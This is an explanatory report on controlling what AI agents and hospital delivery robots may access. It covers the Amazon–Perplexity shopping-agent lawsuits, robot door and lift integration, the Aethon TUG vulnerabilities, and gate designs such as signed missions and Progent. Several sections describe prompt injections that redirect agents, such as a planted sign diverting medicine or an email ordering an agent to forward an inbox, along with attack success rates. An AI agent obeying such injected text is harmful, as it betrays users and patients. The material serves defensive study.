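Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. It takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for the next step (The Fashion Law, *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*). Amazon alleges that the assistant's requests looked like ordinary browsing, that it broke Amazon's terms of service, that Perplexity didn't stop after several warnings, and that private account data passed through Perplexity's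 servers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The judge found that Amazon was likely to win because it hadn't authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). A 2016 case between Facebook and a company called Power Ventures had set a precedent. The appeals court held then that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

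The injunction never took effect, because the courts suspended it during Perplexity's appeal. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it. The court reasoned that Amazon's customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's computers through Perplexity's software. The ruling left the question of consent unanswered. ZwillGen, another law firm, points out that the court didn't decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization, or whether a developer might control another agent closely enough to count as the one gaining access. On 10 September, the court refused to rehear the case.

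Amazon then turned to contract law. It filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, it had begun blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate its conditions of use. In the latest ruling, on 1 December, a federal judge cut parts of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

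Perplexity defends users' right to choose whatever AI they want. It argued that Amazon objects because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for the advertising on its pages (quoted in The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). The appeals court gave this side some support, writing that an injunction would impair consumer choice (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Customers already choose which browser and password manager to use on Amazon's site, and an assistant that does only what they ask could count as another such tool.

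Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says usually work with the restaurants' agreement. It also says that Muse doesn't identify itself, so a third party moves through customers' accounts and handles sensitive data without Amazon's knowledge. Meta responds that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. This helps protect the passwords but doesn't help Amazon tell an agent from a customer, which it may need to do when investigating a fraudulent order.

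Amazon has commercial as well as security motives. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue, which depends on people browsing its pages, at more than $68 billion. Amazon also has its own agent that buys from other brands' websites. That agent identifies itself and lets brands opt out, so Amazon follows roughly the same rules it wants Muse to follow, though its agent keeps visiting a brand's site until the brand objects.

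Muse may also differ legally from Comet. It works through a browser on a virtual machine, apparently not on the customer's own device, so a court could decide that Meta is the one accessing Amazon's computers.

OAuth would make both kinds of consent explicit. The customer would approve the agent on a page run by Amazon, and Amazon would decide which agents could request access and what they could do. Amazon would then know which agent had placed an order, and the customer could cancel the agent's access without changing a password. But Amazon could also refuse every agent that competes with its own. As long as a site can do that, developers have a reason to keep using the customer's login without identifying their agents.

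## Robots at doors, lifts and zone boundaries

Most delivery robots have no arm, so even a robot with permission to enter a ward cannot pull the door open as a nurse does after scanning her card. Someone has to connect the robot's software to the door's motor and to the lift. This connection can do more than a card reader, because the robot can also report when it has passed through the doorway. But anyone who takes control of the robot's software may be able to open doors too.

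### Through a door

A fleet server is a program that assigns errands to a site's robots and directs their traffic. With every check in place, a passage through the ward door would run as follows:

1. As the robot approaches, the fleet server asks the building's access system to open the door. The request names the robot and the door.
2. The access system authenticates the server and checks whether this robot may enter this zone at this hour.
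3. If so, the access system tells the door controller to release the lock and start the motor.
4. The controller reports that the door is moving, then that it is fully open. The robot waits for the second report before it drives on.
5. When the robot's sensors place it beyond the door, the fleet server asks for the door to close.
6. The door closes and locks. The door's position switch confirms this, and the access system logs the end of the passage.

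Open-RMF, free software for coordinating robots of different brands, handles most of these steps. OSRF's *Doors*, a chapter of the software's handbook, describes a door supervisor, a program that forwards a request from the fleet software to the door only if it won't disrupt another robot, for instance by closing the door on it. If someone sends a command directly to the door, the supervisor reverses it. The supervisor prevents collisions but doesn't check permission, and an intruder may get through before it closes the door again.

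A public library in Singapore has connected five doors and a service lift to Open-RMF. According to *Lift and Doors Integration*, part of the project's documentation, each door has a controller box wired to its motor, motion sensor and card access system. The fleet software repeats its request every second and receives the door's status every two seconds, so a single lost message does little harm. The only condition the documentation gives for carrying out a command is that the controller is online, and it doesn't describe the step 2 check of robot, zone and time.

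According to the project's *Design Documents*, a developer connecting a new make of door has to supply functions that open the door, close it and read its state. None of these functions requires the robot's identity. That may be enough for a library, but a hospital pharmacy would have to add its own check of which robot is requesting entry.

### Up in a lift

A lift needs more messages than a door because it has to fetch the robot, carry it to another floor and keep other passengers from sending it elsewhere. In the Singapore library, a ride goes like this:

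1. The fleet software requests the lift for the floor where the robot is waiting.
2. The lift first takes any passengers to the floors they have chosen and cancels calls from people waiting outside. It then switches to robot mode, which it announces on its displays and through a speaker. In this mode, the buttons have no effect.
3. The lift travels to the robot's floor and holds its doors open.
4. The robot drives in, and the fleet software sends the destination. The doors close and the lift moves.
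5. On arrival, the doors open and stay open until the next command. Once the robot has left, the lift returns to normal use.

During the ride, the lift reports its floor, its door state, its mode and the session in control. A session reserves the lift for one robot, so that a second robot can't redirect it. In a request that MrOCW posted to a developers' forum in *RMF does not send a command to board the lift (#531)*, the session's identifier was the robot's name. A name is enough to keep properly behaving robots from interfering with each other, but the network that carries the messages has to authenticate senders to keep out forged requests.

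The library also limits the lift in ways that don't depend on the robot's software. The controller box can't send the lift to the basement, and staff can turn a key to disable robot mode altogether. When something goes wrong, the lift usually returns to normal use:

| Fault | What the lift does | How robot service resumes |
|---|---|---|
| The server loses contact with the lift controller | Returns to normal use | Automatically, once contact is back |
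| The request names an unavailable floor | Returns to normal use | The fleet software sends a valid floor |
| The lift can't enter robot mode within 10 minutes | Returns to normal use | Someone restarts the controller |
| The lift doesn't arrive within 2 minutes | Returns to normal use | Someone restarts the controller |
| The fire alarm goes off | Goes to the first floor and opens its doors | Someone restarts the controller |

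This is sensible for a library, since a fault shouldn't keep people from using the lift. In a hospital, a lost connection could then leave a robot full of medicine in a lift that any visitor can call.

### A badge on the robot or a message from its server

A robot can also open a door with a wireless credential, much as an employee does with a badge. In 2019, Cobalt Robotics gave its security robots a credential that worked with a door's ordinary reader over Bluetooth or RFID, the short-range radio used in many badges (SDM, *Cobalt Solution Allows Robots to Open Doors*, 2019).

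If a robot carries a badge, the access system can treat it as another cardholder, apply its existing rules about zones and hours, and log which badge opened which door. A badge read is also some evidence that the robot is at the door, though an attacker may be able to clone the badge or relay its signal. But the read doesn't show when the robot has passed through, and a lift system also needs the robot's destination.

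A server can send each robot's position to the door and coordinate many robots. The *RoMi-H CHART Framework*, from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, prioritises tasks so that an urgent medicine delivery goes ahead of a drinks delivery. But the door gets the robot's position only from the server. If the server sends the wrong position or an attacker controls the server, a door may open with no robot in front of it.

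A door would be more secure if it opened only after the server had announced the robot's passage and the door itself had read the robot's badge. An attacker who controlled only the server could then no longer open the door remotely.

### The Aethon TUG robots

In December 2021, Asher Brass of Cynerio, which sells security for hospital devices, noticed odd network traffic while working at a client's hospital. The traffic seemed to come from the lift and door sensors, and it led him to the server that controlled the hospital's TUG robots, motorised carts that deliver medicine, meals and laboratory samples. Their maker, Aethon, said they were used in more than 150 hospitals, according to IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots*.

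Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) traces the vulnerabilities to one design error. The security checks ran in the user's web browser, and the server accepted whatever the browser sent. Someone who contacted the server without using the official web page could skip the checks.

There were five flaws, which CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, scores for severity on a scale that ends at 10:

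- Without logging in, an attacker could create an administrator's account and change or delete other users (8.2).
- Without logging in, an attacker could obtain the stored hashes of users' passwords (8.2). Cynerio found that the hashing method was weak enough for an attacker to recover passwords by guessing.
- The channel that carried commands to the robots accepted connections from anyone (9.8).
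- Two pages of the control website let an attacker run code in the browsers of hospital staff (7.6 each).

The third flaw was the most serious because it let an attacker control the robots without an account. The attacker could drive them, cancel their errands, switch off their navigation lasers, and open the drawers that held medicine. The robots could call and ride lifts and open doors, so the attacker could have sent one into areas closed to the public. Other flaws exposed the robots' positions and live camera images.

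The robots at the first hospital weren't connected to the internet, so an attacker would have needed access to the hospital's own network. But Brass found control pages for other hospitals' robots through a Google search, and Cynerio writes that it could control those robots from its laboratory.

Accounts differ on whether anyone exploited the flaws. Brass told IT Brew that he had never tried to, and Aethon's chief executive, Peter Seiff, said that nobody had done so at any site. However, Cynerio's own report describes its researchers sending commands to robots and creating an administrator account, while leaving out most of the dangerous actions. Probably the researchers tested the flaws, and no criminal is known to have used them. CISA knew of no public attack code.

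Seiff also said that the system didn't handle sensitive data, which is hard to accept because the robot's camera films hospital corridors. Cynerio warns in its summary that attackers could access medical records, but the attacks it describes in detail yield pictures, positions and account data.

Cynerio warned the affected hospitals and reported the flaws through CISA. Aethon released patches about a week later, according to IT Brew. Version 24 of the server software fixed all five flaws, and some hospitals' robots also needed new firmware and an operating system update. While the updates were going out, Aethon changed the firewalls at hospitals known to be vulnerable so that nobody could reach the robots from the internet. CISA published its advisory in April 2022, and HC3, part of the US health department, passed it on to hospitals on 13 April in its *ICS Advisory* (2022). Both advised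 hospitals to keep such servers off the internet and separate from the business network.

To fix the underlying error, the server had to check each request itself, since a firewall wouldn't have stopped anyone already on the hospital's network from sending commands. Even with that fix, the doors and lifts depend on the server unless they check something the server can't forge, such as the robot's badge or a signed mission.

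### What the standards cover

So far, each company has connected robots to lifts and doors in its own way, which the British trade body MTA describes as expensive and incompatible. Singapore was early to address this with TR 93, a technical reference published in 2021. Changi General Hospital and the engineering firm HOPE Technik led the work on it. Its successor is SS 713, Singapore Standards' *Data exchange between robots, lifts and automated doorways to enable autonomous operations* (2025).

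SS 713 sets the minimum data that robots, lifts and automatic doors must exchange. It also sets hardware requirements and safety considerations for connecting robots to lifts, whether the lift takes digital messages or simple electrical signals. Unlike the summary of TR 93, the summary of SS 713 includes communication during fire evacuation and power failure. The SS 713 summary doesn't mention authentication. The full 35-page standard may require it, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a product that meets SS 713 checks who is calling the lift.

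International work has a similar scope but is less advanced. The first part of ISO 26159, *Robotics — Infrastructure for robot applications*, is to set out the general framework, including which messages to exchange and in what order. Security is one of the framework's aims, and it lists security and alarm systems among the things a robot may need to connect to. Work on the second part, which covers lifts and automatic doors, began in November 2025, according to DIN, the German standards body. This part excludes specific message protocols, and ISO's description of it covers fire and power failure but doesn't mention authentication.

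A separate draft from ISO's lift committee, ISO TS 8100-11, *Lifts for the transport of persons and goods*, defines a shared vocabulary for lifts and the systems that connect to them, including robots, and specifies related safety functions. It uses two communication standards, oneM2M and OPC UA, as examples. Both include authentication, but a lift maker could adopt the vocabulary without turning it on.

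The published descriptions therefore cover compatible messages and safe behaviour in emergencies, but none includes a requirement that a door verify a message's sender. Until the full texts make clear whether this is required, a hospital would have to write the requirement into its own contract.

### How often a robot gets through

A robot with an arm can turn door handles and press lift buttons without connecting to the building's systems. *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* (Schulze, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of one such robot, which carried out 119 delivery and messaging tasks in a care home for elderly people and a university office building in Germany. A supervisor accompanied the robot and stepped in when necessary.

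| | Care home | Office building |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.6% of 79 | 80.0% of 40 |
| Doors opened | 94.8% of 115 | 88.1% of 42 |
| Average time per door | 1 min 45 s | 2 min 7 s |
| Lift rides completed | 41 of 44 | 22 of 25 |
| Average time per ride | 2 min 7 s | 2 min 48 s |

The failures add up over an errand. If a robot succeeds at each door with probability d and at each lift ride with probability r, and the failures are independent, it completes an errand with m doors and n rides with probability

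dᵐrⁿ

At the care home's success rates, a robot would complete about 74% of errands with three doors and two lift rides (0.948³ × 0.932²) and need help with the rest.

Many of the difficulties came from using equipment designed for people. The lift doors stayed open for only six seconds, and mirrors in the car confused the depth cameras. A connected lift would wait for the robot and wouldn't need its buttons pressed. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how well robots that open doors by message would perform, and Schulze and colleagues didn't test any such robots.

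The robot also couldn't open self-closing doors, because it has to let go of the handle partway through. Locked ward doors and fire doors are usually self-closing, so this robot would probably fail at the doors where access control matters most.

### People who follow and doors that stay open

When a robot opens a door, a person can walk in behind it. Suppose the robot needs four seconds to clear the doorway. With the library's timing, the fleet software may register up to two seconds late that the door is open, and its request to close may take another second, so the door could stand fully open for up to seven seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost ten metres in that time. More frequent messages could cut the open time to a little over four seconds, but that is still long enough for a person close behind to follow the robot in.

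A nurse might ask a stranger following her through a door what he is doing there. A robot could detect him with its sensors and wait until he leaves, but during visiting hours that might take a long time. A stronger defence is a pair of doors with a small space between them. The second door opens only after the first has locked and a sensor has detected nothing in the space except the robot. This takes room and money, and slows every delivery.

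Lifts have the same weakness. A visitor normally needs a card to select a restricted floor, but someone who steps in with the robot gets there without one. Schulze and colleagues' robot waits for an empty car and asks to ride alone, but they acknowledge that nothing stops people from getting in anyway.

A door can also stay open because of a software error. In *Missing adapter_door_request to close door (#404)*, the Open-RMF user cwrx777 reported that a delivery robot had passed through a door without sending a request to close it. Ten seconds later, a second robot went through and sent a close request, but the supervisor software kept the door open because it still had the first robot's request to open it on file. A developer explained that the software had changed the first robot's route while it was in the doorway, and the new plan didn't include the step of closing the door.

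The Robot Report says a later release handles doors correctly after a change of route. The developer had also considered letting each request to open expire, which would deal with other causes of a door staying open, such as a robot breaking down before it can send a request to close. If a request lasted five seconds and the server renewed it every second, the door would stay open if a few messages were lost but close soon after the server stopped sending them. The door would also need a sensor to keep it from closing on a stranded robot, and an alarm to call someone to move the robot.

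### Wrong positions and old maps

The fleet server uses the robot's own estimate of its position to decide which door to open. Schulze and colleagues' robot located itself by lidar, which worked less well in the office building because the long corridors had few distinctive features. Twice, the robot's estimate there was so far off that it failed to recognise the open lift door and kept calling the lift until a person intervened.

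An error like this could be a security problem where doors open by message. A robot standing in front of the linen store might register its location as the pharmacy and have the pharmacy door opened. The pharmacy would then be open to anyone passing, and the robot wouldn't be there to report that it had gone through. A badge reader or a sensor at the pharmacy door could catch the mistake.

Mismatched names can cause problems even when the robot's position is correct. Open-RMF requires the door names on the robot's map to match those in the building. In MrOCW's case, the fleet software requested floor "L03", the lift reported its floor as "L3", and the robot never received the command to board. The mismatch is a plausible cause, though the report contains no confirmation.

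An outdated map can let a robot into a restricted room if the system that controls access relies on it. Suppose the hospital starts keeping controlled drugs in an ordinary storeroom. If the access system has the new rule, it will refuse entry to a robot that still has last month's map. But if the fleet server alone decides which zones each robot may enter, and it still has the old map, the door will open. The zone rules should therefore be kept in the access system, and the robot should use its map only for navigation.

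### Fire and power failure

People must be able to get out in an emergency, which conflicts with keeping a restricted area locked. Designers can choose a lock that unlocks when the power fails (fail-safe) or one that stays locked (fail-secure). A fail-secure door can have a mechanical handle on the inside, so that people can leave while the outside stays locked. A robot without an arm can't use the handle, so it stays inside until someone fetches it.

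When the power fails, anyone can push open a fail-safe door, but the motor that opens it for the robot stops. The robot runs on a battery and may keep driving, perhaps without a network connection. In the Singapore library, a door controller that has lost contact ignores all requests until it is back online.

In Singapore, CORENET's *Amendments to Fire Code 2023* includes a rule that smoke or heat detectors in the lift lobbies send the lifts to a designated floor. A hospital robot in the lift would arrive there with its load, possibly in a public lobby with the doors open. Its medicine drawers should therefore have their own locks, which the fire alarm doesn't release.

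Robots also mustn't block the way out. Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs* quotes Gerkey of Open Robotics, who wanted robots to move to the sides of the hallways when an alarm sounds. The library project's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* includes a test in which a robot parks in a designated safe spot. A hospital would need such a spot on each side of every fire door, because a robot that stops in the doorway could hold the door open and let smoke through.

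A thief can set off an alarm on purpose to unlock the doors. The hospital can limit this risk by unlocking doors only in the direction of escape, where fire rules allow it, and by having cameras record anyone who goes the other way. An open door during an alarm doesn't extend a robot's permission, so a robot should enter a restricted zone only if its assigned parking spot is there. After the alarm, staff have to search the restricted rooms before locking them again, because the log has no record of people who came through an unlocked door.

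## Checking each action after entry

An instruction injected through an email, a document or a sign on a wall can redirect an AI agent after it has passed every check at the entrance. The agent's key, software and token remain valid.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents follow such instructions, using AgentDojo, a test that gives an agent office, banking and travel tasks and plants hostile instructions in the material it has to read. An agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, carried out the attacker's task in 39.9% of cases, and one based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 6.8%. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who could try ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

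The gate therefore has to check each action against a reference as the agent takes it. For a robot, this reference can be a signed description of the errand.

### A signed mission for a robot

Ordinary safety checks look for collisions, excessive force and excessive speed, so they can miss an attack that makes a robot carry medicine smoothly to the wrong ward. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) calls this safety-compliant mission hijacking. Its defence is to require every action to match a mission that the operator signed in advance.

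In their example, a hospital robot has to take medicine package P1 from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. Its mission would look roughly like this (the speed limit and the state condition are invented):

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | This mission, this one robot and the operator who signs |
| Task | The request in ordinary words, kept only as an explanation |
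| Actions | Drive, pick up, deliver |
| Objects | Package P1 |
| Regions | Pharmacy Desk A, the public corridor, Station 101 |
| Limits | At most one metre per second |
| State conditions | Deliver only while carrying P1 |
| Expiry | 14:30 |
| Nonce | A number used for this mission only, which helps the gate refuse a second use |
| Risk policy | How many people must approve which actions |
| Version | The version of the mission format |

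A program drafts these fields from the operator's request, possibly with the help of a language model. If the request is ambiguous, such as "bring the package to the office" in a building with ten offices, the program has to ask. The operator then checks the fields and signs a hash of them. After that, each action goes through these steps:

1. The planner, a language model, reads the task and the robot's observations and proposes an action.
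2. A translation program converts the proposal into fixed fields, including the type of action, the object, the destination, the speed, the tool and the provenance of the values. If a protected field is missing or ambiguous, the program rejects the action instead of guessing.
3. The authorization gate checks the signature and the expiry time. It also checks that the mission names this robot and that nobody has completed or revoked it. It then compares the action with the mission, field by field, and looks for any extra approval the action needs.
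4. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe.
5. The robot acts only if both gates accept.

In symbols, the robot may carry out action a in state s at time t only if

a ∈ Π_M(s, t) and S(s, a) = 1

Here Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M allows in state s at time t, and S is the safety test, which gives 1 for a safe action. The state includes the robot's position and load, so the set changes during the errand. For instance, once the robot has delivered package P1, the mission no longer allows the robot to pick it up.

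The gate also needs a rule about which sources may change which fields. Chepuri and Srivastava give this example:

| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Authenticated operator | Create or change ordinary mission fields |
| Authorized supervisor | Approve exceptional or high-risk actions |
| Trusted position and state system | Update the robot's position and other verified facts about its state |
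| Text seen by the camera, nearby speech | Describe the surroundings, but change no mission field |
| Retrieved document | Supply information, unless someone has authenticated it separately |
| Language model | Propose actions, but grant no permission |

A single prompt to the planner may mix text from all of these sources. The gate reads the permitted destination from the signed mission, not the prompt, so it doesn't need to trace which parts of the prompt influenced the model.

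On the way to Station 101, the robot's camera captures a printed notice that the station is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as a change of mission and proposes driving to Station 103. The route is clear and the speed is normal, so the safety gate would accept the action. The authorization gate rejects it because the signed destination is Station 101 and text from the camera can't change that.

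The notice may be true, so the robot can stop and ask, and the operator can sign a new version of the mission with Station 103 as the destination. The robot can't settle the question by itself, so a false notice can't redirect the medicine, though it may still delay it.

### 240 attacks on two planners

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 forbidden but physically safe actions and 7 legitimate ones by hand. The safety gate alone accepted all 18. With both gates, the prototype rejected the 11 forbidden actions and accepted the 7 legitimate ones.

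They then attacked two planners, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5 7B. In half of the trials, they used fixed texts that became more insistent over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the planner's model read the planner's last answer and rewrote the attack. Each row of the table covers six kinds of attack, with ten trials of each.

| Planner | Attack text | Planner followed it | Gate rejected the action |
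|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

The planners had different weaknesses. When a fixed text changed the mission's goal, as the notice about Station 103 does, Qwen followed it in all ten trials and Claude in none. But Claude accepted a substitute object in all ten trials with fixed texts. Neither model obeyed an instruction to use a tool or sensor that the mission didn't include. A hospital that relied on the planner's resistance would have to retest every kind of attack whenever it changed the model.

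The perfect score confirms that the code rejects an action when one of its fields lies outside the mission, which takes only a simple comparison once the software has translated the action into fields correctly. The trials also show that real planners propose forbidden actions. They don't show that the translation would work for a robot in a corridor, because the actions existed only as symbols in a program. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and leave tests in a simulator and with robot control software for later.

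The evidence on useful work is even more limited, consisting of the 7 legitimate actions. The paper doesn't report whether the planner returned to its original task after the 109 rejected actions.

In one failure during the trials, the planner proposed returning to base, which should have been allowed only when the battery was low. The gate accepted the action because the mission didn't include that condition. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and ran the same action again, the gate rejected it.

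### What the guarantee assumes

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that the gate never accepts an action outside a validly signed mission, as long as nobody can forge the signature and the checking program is correct. The proof covers the mission as written, so if the operator confirms the wrong station, or permits "all packages" to save time, the gate will enforce that choice.

It also depends on the robot's recorded position being correct. If the robot registers its location as Station 101 while it stands at Station 103, the gate will accept the delivery. Errors of this kind can happen without an attacker. The robot in the German office building, for example, couldn't recognise an open lift in front of it.

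The gate's clock and its record of completed missions have to be reliable too. If the system restores an old copy of the record after a crash, a finished mission may become valid again. The gate also checks only the commands that pass through it, so an attacker who can send commands directly to the motors, as was possible on the TUG robots before their update, doesn't need to deceive the planner.

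### Rules for an agent's tool calls

A software agent affects the world through tool calls, each with a name and arguments, such as the recipient and text of an email. Progent, which Shi and colleagues built, checks every call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a number being below a limit, a recipient being on a list or a text matching a pattern. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it usually sends the agent the reason and a request to try another way.

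Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model writes it from the user's task and revises it as the agent works. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email, by its sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a chat service. The model proposes rules for reading recent mail, looking up the account and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they require approval.
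3. The agent looks up the account name. The model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient, which needs no approval.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes a rule for sending email, this too requires approval.
5. The agent tries to send the inbox anyway. No rule allows it, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

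To decide whether a new policy adds permissions, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If P′ allows at least one call that P doesn't, someone has to approve the change. Injected text can corrupt the rules the model writes, but it can't prevent the solver from detecting an added permission.

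However, the solver can't distinguish a legitimate addition from a malicious one, so the approver has to. In the example, the request to post on Slack and the request to forward the inbox both came from an email.

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of handling approval on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
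| First policy only, never revised | 2.5% |
| Every added permission approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A careful reviewer checks the first policy and every addition | 0% |

Progent with automatic approval reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second test, ASB. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. With hand-written rules, no attacks succeeded.

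The 1.0% is impressive, but the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to it, because this set-up approved every addition. The attacks failed mainly because GPT-4o wrote good rules. Shi and colleagues also attacked the rule-writing model, for example by injecting a request to allow all tools, but this raised the success rate only slightly. The 0% depends on the assumption that a reviewer never grants unlimited access to a sensitive tool and always spots a malicious address.

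Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it on both tests, though they show the completion rates in charts without giving numbers. Revising the policy helped, since an agent restricted to its first policy completed fewer tasks.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on complete, correct rules, and warns that a hostile tool result could trigger an update that loosens them. The warning seems to concern an earlier version, since the solver now catches every loosening. It still applies to anyone who turns on automatic approval.

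The same critique points out that Progent covers only tool calls. If injected text makes an agent give the user false advice, the agent makes no tool call, so no rule applies. Progent also cannot stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. For example, if an agent may book any hotel in Paris, a hotel owner can plant an instruction that makes the agent book that owner's hotel. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from their scope and removed two of them from AgentDojo.

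A user can run Progent as a proxy between a finished agent product and its tools without changing the product, but Progent then cannot check tools built into the product. Developers who add Progent to the agent's own code can check those tools too.

### From an application's operations to permissions

A rule about a tool call protects data only when the agent reaches the data through that tool. If an agent can read a calendar through a tool and also open it in a browser, the owner needs two sets of rules. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead.

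In their system, an application arranges its data as a tree. A calendar has years, which contain months, which contain days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, for example June 2026 and "read". When the agent makes a call, the check runs as follows:

1. A function supplied by the application translates the call and its arguments into the permissions it needs.
2. AC4A subtracts from this need whatever the user has already granted for the same action.
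3. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, AC4A blocks it and shows the user what is missing.

Suppose the user has granted permission to read calendar events in June. If the agent requests events from 15 June to 10 July, AC4A blocks the whole call because the permission doesn't cover the July dates. AC4A also blocks the agent from adding an event on 29 June, because that requires permission to create events.

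For a browser, AC4A uses a configuration file to link parts of a web page to places in the tree, and it covers the forbidden parts with dark boxes before the agent sees the page. Progent can't yet control clicks in a graphical interface, but it needs only a single condition to express a limit such as "spend less than 200 dollars", which AC4A has no convenient way to express.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a simple game and on booking a flight with Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could search for flights but couldn't book one until the user permitted that specific flight, and it needed another permission to read the credit card. The checks worked on both paths in the scenarios they describe. But Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves, and they don't report how many attacks the system stops or how many tasks an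 agent completes under it. Their demonstrations are evidence that the design can work with real applications, but they can't be compared with Progent's percentages.

The mapping from calls to permissions is the weak point. If the application's function lists a call as reading only January when it reads until mid-February, AC4A will allow the call with permission for January alone. Web pages are riskier, because any part of a page that the configuration file doesn't cover stays visible. If Outlook's designers rename a part of the page, a rule that used to hide it may stop matching. Progent blocks whatever no rule covers, which is safer, but doing this on a web page with thousands of elements would probably make the page useless until someone had described most of them.

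A tool can also change its behaviour while its name and arguments stay the same. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service. Progent's rule would still match, and AC4A's function would still return the old permissions. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with a description of the data it reads, the recipients it sends data to and the changes it makes elsewhere. Someone would have to keep these descriptions accurate, and the check would miss any effect they left out.

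### The approved object and the object used

Rules usually refer to things by name, but what a name refers to can change. Suppose an administrator lets an agent read the file "latest report", which is a shortcut to a list of deliveries at the time of approval. Before the agent opens it, an attacker redirects the shortcut to the patients' diagnoses. The name still matches the rule, so a check on the tool call's arguments passes.

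To prevent this, the gate has to identify the object the name refers to, base its decision on that object, and then make sure the operation reaches the same one. It could open the file itself and hand the agent the opened file, so that a later change to the shortcut has no effect. Zhou and Zhang describe Commey's ZTAC, a system for coding agents that identifies the target before deciding and checks again at use.

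The hospital robot's signed mission has a similar gap. It permits package P1, but the robot probably recognises P1 by a label. If someone moves the label to another box, every field of the action still matches the mission, but the patient gets the wrong medicine. A tamper-evident seal, or a weight check at the pharmacy hatch, would help confirm that the box labelled P1 is the right one.

### Permission that changes before the action takes effect

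Permission may no longer hold when the action takes effect, even if the object stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order waits in a queue after approval. The agent's limits are based on tests in calm markets. While the order waits, the market becomes turbulent, the tests no longer apply, and the system lowers the limits. A program that takes the order from the queue and treats it as approved would carry out a trade the agent is no longer allowed to make.

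Shajari's solution is to give the agent's current permissions a version number, which he calls the epoch. Each order carries the number that was current when the system approved it, say 41. If the agent's permissions then change, the number rises to 42. The last enforcement point before the market compares the two numbers and rejects the order because they differ. The order then needs a new approval under the new limits.

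This narrows the gap but may not close it. Unless the system can compare and send in one indivisible step, the permissions can change between the two, and the outdated order still gets through. Shajari tested the design with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The program refused outdated orders in that setting, and he doesn't claim that the result extends to other fields.

Robots make the gap wider because their actions take time. If the gate approves a three-minute drive at 14:29, the robot will still be driving when its mission expires at 14:30. The gate could approve the drive in short stretches instead, with a new check before each.

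Several agents can also exceed a limit together even if each stays within its own. Suppose a nurse permits one dose of a medicine, and the delivery agent passes the job to two robots, each with permission to collect one dose. Both robots pass every check, and two doses reach the patient's bedside. Zhou and Zhang discuss the same problem with purchases and propose a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before it acts. Checking what is left and reserving it must happen as one step, or both robots could reserve the last dose.

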